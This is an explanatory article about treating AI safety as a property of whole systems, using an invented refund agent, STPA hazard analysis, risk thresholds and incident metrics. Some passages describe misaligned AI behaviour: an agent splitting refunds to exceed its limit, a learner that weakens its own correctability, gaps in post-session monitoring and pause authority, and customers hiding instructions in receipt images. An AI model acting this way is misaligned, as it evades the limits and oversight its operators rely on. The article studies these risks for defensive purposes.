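# Safety as a property of deployed AI systems: measuring it, monitoring it and improving it as fast as use grows

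## What it means to call safety a property of a system

An AI model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into a label. An AI system is the model plus everything around it, including its tools and permissions, the safeguards that check its output, its users, the staff who run it and the setting it works in. Deployment means putting the system to real use, inside or outside the company that built it. Whether an output does harm depends on the whole system. Engineers who study accidents in aviation, chemical plants and spaceflight make the same argument about components in their own fields, and much of the vocabulary of AI safety comes from them.

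A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. A language model drafts a reply to each one, and a clerk reads the draft before it is sent. In one request out of 200, the model wrongly concludes that the shop owes the customer money. The clerk discards these 50 bad drafts a month, which takes a few minutes. Then the shop connects the same model to its payment system and lets it pay refunds by itself. The model is now an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as writing text. The shop hasn't retrained the model, which errs as often as before, so any test of the model alone would give the same score. But the shop now pays 50 wrong refunds a month, and will pay more once customers learn which stories work.

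Safety engineers give distinct meanings to several words that people often use interchangeably. Harm is the loss itself. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on building software around machine learning, counts stress, financial loss and damage to society as harms, along with injury. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The refund agent is in a hazardous state whenever it can pay a claim that nobody has checked against the delivery record, even though most of those payments go to honest customers. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it is, usually by multiplying the two. For example, 50 wrong refunds a month at an average of $80 give an expected monthly loss of $4,000. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions.

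### Reliable parts in an unsafe whole

That definition of reliability comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She begins *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by arguing that things can go wrong even when nothing fails. In her view, reliability and safety are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other.

The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its landing legs and software both worked as specified. As the spacecraft came down, its legs unfolded and the movement produced spurious signals. Engineers knew about this noise and considered it normal, but the programmers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software shut off the descent engines too early. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from an accident in which a part breaks. More testing of either part against its own specification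 would not have revealed the problem.

People can be components too. In the Zeebrugge disaster, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep. The first officer had gone up to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The crew had also flooded the forward tanks to lower the bow, because the loading ramp did not suit that type of ship, and the car deck had no partitions to hold back water. In Leveson's reading, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the voyage each made reasonable decisions given what they knew, but none of them saw how their decisions affected the others. The sleeping crewman does not fit this account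 well, because he plainly failed to do his job, but a ship that can capsize because one man oversleeps also has a design problem. A few years earlier, a sister ship had faced the same hazard when it sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, but conditions were more favourable and it arrived without incident.

The refund agent could have the same kind of accident as the lander. Suppose the model follows its instructions to refund any parcel that a customer reports missing, the payment tool pays whatever the model requests, and a fraud check holds any single refund above $500. A thief who falsely reports ten $60 parcels missing would receive $600, even though every part meets its specification.

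It works the other way round as well. A fail-safe device breaks into a harmless state, so it can break often without hurting anyone. The shop could get by with a mediocre model if every payment waited a day in a queue where a clerk could cancel it. Making a part more reliable can even do damage. Leveson's example is a pressure tank: thicker walls burst less often, but they burst at a higher pressure and the explosion is worse. The textbook chapter adds the obvious remedy, a relief valve, which makes even the thin-walled tank safer. (A shop whose model errs once in 20,000 requests will probably let the clerk go.)

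Most of this carries over to AI, with one added difficulty. In Leveson's terms, a failure is a departure from a requirement, so where nobody has written a requirement, nothing counts as failure or unreliability. Nobody can write a full specification for a model that answers any question, so "reliable model" has no clear meaning outside narrow tasks. The shop can still state the hazard of paying on an unchecked claim. The textbook advises treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing around it. The chapter also makes the stronger claim that a model by itself cannot be unsafe. Taken literally, that would leave the people who train models with very little to do about safety, and in 2024 people began to argue about the claim publicly.

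### Can a model be safe on its own?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue against the model-centred view, mainly because the model usually lacks the information that separates a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email. It mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click on a link, but the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. Similarly, a student's homework question looks like anyone else's question, and an adversary can assemble disinformation from accurate summaries of real news stories. Since the adversary decides what the model sees, better training will not supply the missing context, and a model that guesses will both miss real misuse and turn away innocent people. Narayanan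 and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email scanners, lists of malicious links, and checks on whole accounts, where an analyst can examine hundreds of queries instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the claim mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Their original list of exceptions included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check who consented. They moved the example and added that many developers will accept refusing all requests for nudes, but not all requests for emails. That correction may be the most useful part of the essay, because it replaces a question of principle with the practical question of how many harmless requests a model must refuse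 to stop one harmful request that looks just like them.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, which accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but objects that its conclusion is too general. O'Keefe argues that some interventions make sense on the model and others on the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes judgement in each case. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless.

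The original essay is mostly right about misuse. Where harmful and harmless requests look alike and the harmless ones are common and valuable, the model is a poor place for the defence. Agents have since complicated the essay's phishing example, because a model that writes the email, builds the page behind the link and sends them both has enough context to identify the scam. But with some effort, an adversary can split the work between separate sessions so that neither contains both parts, which again makes the requests hard to distinguish from harmless ones.

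The argument from missing context does not apply when an agent has the information it needs and still exceeds its instructions. Say the shop forbids the refund agent to pay more than $100 on any one order, and the agent calms an angry customer with two refunds of $60 on the same order. The model could see the limit, the order and the earlier payment. Training a model to keep to its limits would help this shop and every other business that uses the same model. O'Keefe has the stronger argument in this case. Still, a payment tool that adds up the refunds on each order would block the second payment whatever the model did, and the tool is the part that the shop can inspect.

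Safety engineers at the University of York draw the same distinction. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls safety judged in a specific use "downstream" and safety judged for a general model "upstream". Its downstream example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works next to frail people who move unpredictably, so the designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. The two safety analyses have little in common, even though the robot is the same. Engineers sometimes analyse a part without knowing its use, but the York engineers found this hard even for an electric car motor, because a car may have one motor on an axle or one at each wheel and the analysis has to cover every layout. A general-purpose language model has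 far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues apply this to the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's levels for a model's ability to help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. In downstream terms, such an ability is not a hazard, because it harms nobody until someone uses it. They compare it to an aircraft engine bursting its casing, a single event with consequences throughout the aircraft. They also borrow the idea of a common cause, a single fault that makes many things fail together. This is the best justification for model-level work, because when thousands of systems run on one model, they share its weaknesses, and no single operator can remove them.

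These writers all ask whether a system is safe as it stands. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that this is not enough for agents that can alter their own learning, because a test only shows how an agent behaves at the time. Such an agent must also remain "teachable", meaning that after any change it is permitted to make to itself, it can still take in new human information, such as corrections, revised limits or different goals, and act on it. Their simplest example is a learner with two inputs, reward for doing its task and correction from people. Over time, and without necessarily intending to, it edits its own learning rule in ways that make correction count for less. It keeps improving at the task, its updates still run and it looks fine from outside, but the same amount of correction changes it less each month.

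This is a position paper with a small synthetic study, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have seen the effect in deployed systems. Their argument applies fully only to agents that rewrite how they learn. If the shop's staff can restore last month's version of the refund agent, and the agent cannot interfere, much of the worry goes away. Whether the agent stays correctable therefore depends partly on permissions, which are part of the system.

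### Same model, different arrangement

The evidence so far consists of arguments and accident reports. Two experiments from late 2026 come closer to a direct test because they keep the model the same and change how people organise copies of it. Both came from a research fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic, so they are not fully independent of each other.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In the main task, the agents had to write a program that reads a hospital patient's record and decides whether to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.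 No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445 even if no one is treated unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study. Its team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases, which means 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted how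 a team would behave on one task from how the model behaved alone, or even from how a team of its copies behaved on the other task.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points, which shrank to four once the analysis took these three behaviours into account. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after studies of bystanders who each wait for someone else to help. The explanation is plausible for sepsis but weak for the recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Because the researchers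 observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most effective change was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This raised the teams' score on the sepsis task by 32 points, above the single agent's, and closed about two thirds of the gap on the recommender.

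"Safety" here means favoring one of two incompatible goals. The teams that missed more patients also spent less money, a choice that might be defensible in other settings but is hard to defend when, according to the brief, a missed case is fatal.

In the second experiment, each agent worked for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something scarce. It compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives some of the results. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic rows show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one.

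| What the users share | Model | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |
| Clinic calendar, all facts in one call | GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% |

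In a fourth setting, which involved shared food orders and bookings, the single agent met one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes differed between tasks. With the computing budget, agents stopped taking part as groups grew. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents ever acted, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. With the shared orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without changes fixed 46%. That fix changed the ordering platform, not the model. Putting a lead in charge of checkout did no better than a rerun, although a lead worked well for the computing budget. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised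 Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate agents evidently don't have to do worse than a single agent, but each arrangement needed its own fix.

Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured how well a group used a shared resource, which is not a direct measure of harm, although a patient missing an urgent appointment is close enough to count. The single agent could also see every request, so part of its advantage came from having more information, but that cannot explain all of it. Among the urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book when the facts were scattered, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact 57% of the time.

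### Three demands

If safety is a property of the system, whoever runs the system has to establish it at the system level, which requires being able to measure it, monitor it in use, and improve it as fast as use grows.

Measuring safety is harder than it sounds. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise a school of researchers who counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Nearly any organisation passes that test, because one can imagine a catastrophe every second. Dulac and colleagues ask instead for accident rates on a particular activity over a common period of operation. For the shop, that would be the number of wrong refunds per 10,000 requests in a month, with this model, these permissions and this payment tool.

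The figure goes out of date as soon as the shop raises the payment limit or adds a second agent, and the team experiments show how much such a change can affect it. So somebody has to keep counting wrong refunds after release. This requires the system to be monitorable, meaning that people can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. They also have to decide what makes a refund wrong before they can count them.

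Finally, safety has to improve as fast as use grows. If requests double to 20,000 a month and the agent still errs once in 200, the shop pays 100 wrong refunds a month instead of 50. To stay at 50, it has to halve the error rate in the time use takes to double, and it can tell whether it has done so only if it counts wrong refunds the same way before and after the fix.

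## Stating a safety claim that can be tested

A safety claim is a statement that a named system, in a named use, keeps a named harm below a stated level. "Our refund agent is safe" does not qualify, because no number of wrong payments would prove it false. To make the claim testable, a company has to decide what belongs to the system, which losses it wants to prevent, how they could happen and how many it will accept.

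From here on, the example is an invented company much larger than the shop with 10,000 requests. Like the shop's, its refund agent reads customers' messages and issues payments by itself, but it handles 1,000,000 tasks a month at launch. A task is one customer's request, from the first message to the last. The company worries most about losing money to payments that nobody authorised. It claims that the agent makes fewer than 1 such payment per 100,000 tasks, or fewer than 10 a month at launch volume.

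Safety engineers can get to a claim like this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which no part fails, and companies in aviation, defence and car-making use it widely, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts define what they want to prevent, draw a model of who controls what, look for commands that would create a hazard, and work out why anyone or anything would give those commands.

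### Boundary, losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around everything the designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear plant, for instance, can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city. For the refund service, the boundary includes the model, its instructions, the payment tool, the order and delivery records, the clerks who handle difficult cases and the manager who sets the refund rules. It also includes the warehouse, where a separate program pays a refund whenever staff scan a returned parcel. Customers, their banks and the courier are outside the boundary.

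A loss can be anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including lost money, reputation or privacy. If the loss is "a payment that nobody authorised", the company must define "authorised" before anyone can count such payments. A payment could count as authorised if the refund rules allow it on the facts in the company's records, or if an employee with the power to approve it did so. Under that definition, a customer who lies about a missing parcel and gets a refund that the rules allow has received an authorised payment. The company may want to prevent that fraud too, but it is a different loss and needs its own claim.

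STPA adds a condition to the earlier definition of a hazard, which is that it must be a state that the system never needs to be in. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard, because an airline that prevented it would have no business. Brake failure isn't a hazard either, since it is a fault in one part and only a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten. Three will do for the refund service:

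1. The service can pay a claim without a check against the order and delivery records.
2. The service can send a refund to an account other than the one that paid for the order.
3. The records show an order as unrefunded after the service has refunded it.

The stale record arises only from the way the parts interact. The agent and the warehouse program both check the payment ledger before they pay, but the ledger records the warehouse's payments only overnight. A customer who returns a parcel in the morning and writes to the agent in the afternoon can get two refunds where the rules allow one. This can happen even though the agent read the ledger correctly, the warehouse program paid for a parcel that had arrived, and the ledger updated on schedule. If 1,000 customers a month do both on the same day and one in 20 of them gets both refunds, the company makes 50 unauthorised payments, five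 times its limit, even though the model made no mistakes.

### Commands that create the hazards

Engineers call the model of who controls what a control structure. It places each controller above the thing it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the refund service, the manager sets the rules and can suspend the agent, the agent instructs the payment tool, and the tool moves the money. Feedback comes from the ledger, delivery records and customer complaints. Every controller acts on information about the thing it controls, and accidents often begin when that information is wrong or late. For example, the agent's information about warehouse refunds can be a day old.

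Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to two commands in the refund service.

| What goes wrong | Agent issues a refund | Manager suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | A customer goes without money that the company owes | The agent keeps paying unchecked claims |
| The command is wrong in the circumstances | The agent pays into an account named in a customer's message | Customers wait for no reason |
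| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the ledger shows the warehouse's refund | The manager acts hours after the wrong payments began |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a payment is a single event | The manager restarts the agent before anyone has fixed the fault |

Every unsafe command should trace back to a hazard on the list. If one doesn't, the list may be incomplete. Here, no listed hazard covers the customer who goes unpaid or the customers who wait. An agent that refused every request would meet the company's claim, so the company needs a second claim, about refunds it owes but fails to pay.

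Inverting each hazard gives a limit, which STPA calls a constraint. The service must pay refunds only into the account that paid for the order, and it must not refund any order twice. Further constraints cover what must happen if these are broken. For example, if the service does refund an order twice, someone must notice and prevent more double refunds. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a technical solution this early. A company that immediately decides to speed up the ledger may never consider letting only one program pay refunds.

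The last step is to look for causes. The manager might suspend the agent too late because complaints arrive in a weekly report, or because the finance director has to agree first.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Researchers who applied STPA to frontier AI also found slow feedback and slow approval. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent working inside a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. They were most concerned about losing human control over the developer's code and infrastructure. They assumed the developer already had substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, restricted environments for at least some agents, and human review of new code. They listed six losses and eight hazards, and modelled three controllers: a safety and security team, the software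 engineer and the agent.

One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. The safety team could contribute to this by shutting down an agent only after it has done damage, either because the decision procedure is slow or because the warning is still in a queue. A delayed warning looks realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has ended, so the agent's new code may already be in use when the risk score arrives.

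Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to check whether published safety documents assign each task to somebody. They found that nobody was named as having the power to pause or restrict a system, and that one role could widen a deployment but none could narrow it. They used another related method to look for ways that sound controls become less effective in ordinary use. For example, a developer may switch to a new model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.

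The researchers argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed these problems. That is plausible, but they ran no such tests. They had no operational data, estimated no likelihoods and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They also accept that other analysts might draw the system differently. Their results give developers a list of things to check, but do not show that any developer has these faults. The evidence for STPA is also weaker than its handbook suggests. The handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found everything that older methods found, and more. Writing about HAZOP, the most common method in chemical plants, Leveson now says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have weaknesses, such as STPA teams with little experience.

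### How much is tolerable

STPA does not produce a number, and Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints instead of by the probability of failure. The handbook gives an example of why an engineer might distrust such probabilities. A manufacturer of aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. That figure was a prediction, whereas the refund company's figure is a limit. The company can use STPA to decide which payments to count, then check whether the count exceeds the limit.

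An organisation's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept, and a complete statement of it covers both how bad the harm is and how likely. At an average of $80, ten unauthorised payments cost the refund company $800 a month, and checking a million requests by hand would cost far more. Safety engineers describe a risk as "as low as reasonably practicable" when reducing it further would take unreasonable effort. One payment could still be far larger than the average, so the company also needs a cap. If the payment tool rejects anything above $500, nine unauthorised payments can cost at most $4,500.

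The company can choose this figure itself because it is mostly risking its own money. That is harder to defend when other people would be harmed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of risk limits from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set their own limits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI still lets its signatories pick the numbers, but they have to justify them. It asks for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and an explanation of how the signatories use them, as quoted in the Future of Life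 Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are the documents in which the companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention, through 25% for a partial treatment, to 100% for an exemplary one. Two other researchers reviewed the first scores, and the team combined them using weights that reflected its own view of what matters most.

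Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the other nine companies less than 10%. Most companies described the harms they wanted to avoid. Meta scored 75% on that criterion because it named catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, and xAI gave figures for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But no company stated how likely such an outcome could be before it became unacceptable, or documented how it had arrived at its tolerance. The refund company would be in the same position if it carefully defined an unauthorised payment but left out "fewer than 1 per 100,000".

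The study scored the frameworks against a demanding standard, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The standard comes from an earlier paper co-written by one of the study's researchers. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, to write its framework, one of the 12 scored. The researchers scored only documents, so a company would score badly if its strict limits were unpublished and could score well even if it ignored the limits it published. The central finding doesn't depend on the scoring, though, because anyone can check whether the frameworks state a probability.

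Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the new versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as fuller but sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. Between the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the grade for safety frameworks rose for Anthropic (C+ to B-), Meta (D+ to C-) and Alibaba (F to D-), fell for Google DeepMind (C+ to C) and xAI (D+ to D), and stayed the same for OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The grades show modest and uneven progress overall, but they do not show whether risk tolerances have improved, because they cover whole frameworks.

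Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate that they also consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it made a related argument that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does and that it would fall behind if it slowed down, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. A relative limit makes a poor test, even though this reasoning may describe the competition accurately. If the refund company promised only to do no worse than its rivals, the promise would become easier to keep whenever a rival got worse. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise in this way without anyone detecting it.

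### Writing down the assumptions

The refund company can now write its claim in full. In each calendar month, the refund service as a whole makes fewer than 1 payment per 100,000 tasks that neither the refund rules nor an authorised employee allows. Showing that the rate really is that low takes statistics and a great many tasks. The claim also holds only under certain assumptions:

- The model, its instructions and its tools are the ones that the company tested.
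- The payment tool refuses any refund above $500 and any account other than the original one.
- A refund from the warehouse appears in the ledger before the agent can pay on the same order.
- Customers' requests resemble those in the tests, including the share of people who try to cheat.

Someone has to notice when an assumption stops being true. Leveson describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that the catalyst in the reactors did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactors. The composition of the catalyst changed over time, and nobody repeated the tests. During a restart the two substances reacted, the pressure rose and a reactor exploded. The plant's designers and operators had all believed this reaction was impossible. A routine check on whether the catalyst had changed could have warned them,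 and the refund company needs the same kind of check on its model version.

### How claims go wrong

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in the definition of a hazard, because the definition should explain what "unsafe" means. AI companies similarly use "severe" without defining it. Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and Stelling and colleagues scored the company 10% on how well it described its risk tolerance. If the refund company promised to make no "significant" unauthorised payments, it could decide after each one that the payment had not been significant.

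A claim can also be precise and cover too little of the system. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but this meant it disabled cars that customers took on ferries, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a similar weakness in AI security testing, where testers attack the model instead of the system and fail to connect their results to real harm. If the refund company tested only its agent, with an up-to-date ledger, it would find no double refunds and expect none after launch.

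Foreseeable misuse is easy to leave out of a safety claim because it isn't what the system is for. Some customers will falsely claim that a manager has already approved their refund, or hide instructions to the agent in a photograph of a receipt. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list such misuse systematically. STPA can cover it without a separate method, since it assumes worst-case conditions and treats deliberate and accidental causes alike. But an error rate measured on honest customers will be far too low once a working trick spreads online.

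Harms that nobody listed are the hardest to deal with. All 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to make the search more systematic. Analysts list everyone an agent affects, including people who never use it, ask what each of them values and turn each value into a possible loss. In the paper's example, a calendar agent finds that a work meeting clashes with a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. A company that listed only missed meetings as losses would count this as a success. Even a careful search depends on whom the analysts ask, because people disagree far more about what counts as harm from AI than they do about a plane crash, as *From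 Silos to Systems* (2024) points out.

### Systems without a fixed use

All of this assumes that the analysts know what the system is for. In STPA, they judge whether a command is unsafe by its circumstances, and a general-purpose assistant can meet almost any circumstances, so nobody could draw up the table of unsafe commands for every use. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies adapt and reuse the same model across many industries, with no standard way to list what depends on it or who is responsible where one company's product connects to another's.

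Doshi and colleagues largely accept the objection and recommend building narrower agents. Their calendar agent has three tools and two rules, one of which requires it to email every attendee after it changes an event. A separate program would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the agent following them. In a formal model of the design, they found leaks of private data without the rules and none with them. They have not yet built the enforcing program, and narrow agents would not protect people who keep using general ones.

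Another reply is to analyse one use of a general model at a time. Carlucci and colleagues could study a coding agent because the tools, permissions and staff inside one developer are limited. The York engineers' humanoid robot needed separate analyses for the care home and the factory for much the same reason. Analysts can also start from the actions the assistant can take. People may ask it about anything, but it may have only a dozen tools for sending messages, deleting files or spending money, and a company can limit each of them. This approach fails when users connect new tools, and it misses the harm from bad advice, which requires no tools.

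AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead, of the kind the York engineers discussed. Developers can use such a threshold to decide when to add safeguards. But as Ziosi and colleagues argue, the likelihood of harm also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it. A capability threshold therefore can't replace a limit on harm.

The objection holds against any single claim that a general-purpose system is safe, but it does not rule out claims about particular uses, or about particular actions such as payments. A developer that makes several of these narrower claims will still have users whose activity none of them covers. It could estimate the share of these users and publish that figure with the claims.

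## Turning the claim into a number

The refund company has promised fewer than 1 unauthorised payment per 100,000 tasks, and its definition of "authorised" determines which payments to count. It still has to choose what to divide the count by, how to weigh a large payment against a small one and what to compare the result with. It also has to say how much of the result could be due to chance.

### Failures per what?

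A count of incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of use. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's tally of documented AI incidents, which rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell. If journalists reported a larger share of incidents, the true number may not have risen.

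The choice of denominator can also change the answer. Suppose in one month the refund agent handles 1 million tasks for 500,000 customers, who send 8 million messages. It makes 8 unauthorised payments, each to a different customer. The company then releases a version that asks more questions. The numbers of tasks and customers stay the same, but messages double to 16 million and unauthorised payments rise to 12, 9 of which go to one thief.

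| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments per 100,000 messages | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Unauthorised payments per 100,000 tasks | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Customers who received one, per 100,000 customers | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The new version's rate of wrong payments is 25% lower per message and 50% lower per customer, but 50% higher per task, which breaks the company's limit. The task is the right unit here because each task is an opportunity to make a wrong payment, and sending more messages doesn't create more of those opportunities. For a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, the rate per user matters more. If one in every 100,000 messages contains a dangerous answer, somebody who sends 1,000 messages a month has an 11% chance of getting one within a year.

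Robotaxis raise the same problem. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) looked at state data on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its cars drove 18% more miles in California but gave 3% fewer rides, because they spent more time driving empty. Reported collisions fell from 291 to 201, a drop of 41% per mile but 29% per ride.

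### Severity, comparisons and early signals

*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, draws on a 2023 workshop and suggests measuring harm by how badly it affects each person and how many people the system reaches. A small harm to each of millions of users can then count as much as a grave harm to a few. The refund company can weight harm in dollars. If the old version's 8 unauthorised payments averaged $80 and the new version's 12 average $30, the monthly loss falls from $640 to $360 even though the new version breaks the limit. The company should publish both the number of unauthorised payments and the dollar loss, so that readers can see how often its controls fail and how much those failures cost.

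Most harms have no common unit, and any rule for how many broken arms equal a death is a value judgement. Traffic researchers largely avoid making that judgement by choosing several levels of severity and counting the crashes at or above each one. Waymo, for example, reports crashes with "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths. If it counted serious injuries alone, a change that turned serious injuries into deaths would look like an improvement.

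The company can compare the agent's rate with its own limit and with the record of the clerks who did the job before. If the clerks made 3 unauthorised payments per 100,000 tasks, even the new version does better than they did. But the comparison is fair only if the agent and the clerks handled the same kind of request, and companies tend to give an agent the easy ones first.

Unauthorised payments are harm. The company will also see early signals, such as the number of times the payment tool blocks a refund above $500. Blocked attempts are far more common than wrong payments, so a change shows up sooner, but it is harder to interpret. If blocks rise from 400 to 900 a month, the agent may have got worse, or more thieves may be targeting an agent that has not changed. No blocks at all could mean that the tool is broken. A signal can also stay flat while harm falls. According to Hubbard, Waymo's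 remote staff helped its cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, while collisions per mile fell by 41%.

### The rule of three

Before launch, the company runs the agent on 10,000 test tasks and finds no unauthorised payments. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

If the agent fails on any one task with probability p, it gets through that task safely with probability 1 − p. It gets through n independent tasks safely with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

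(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

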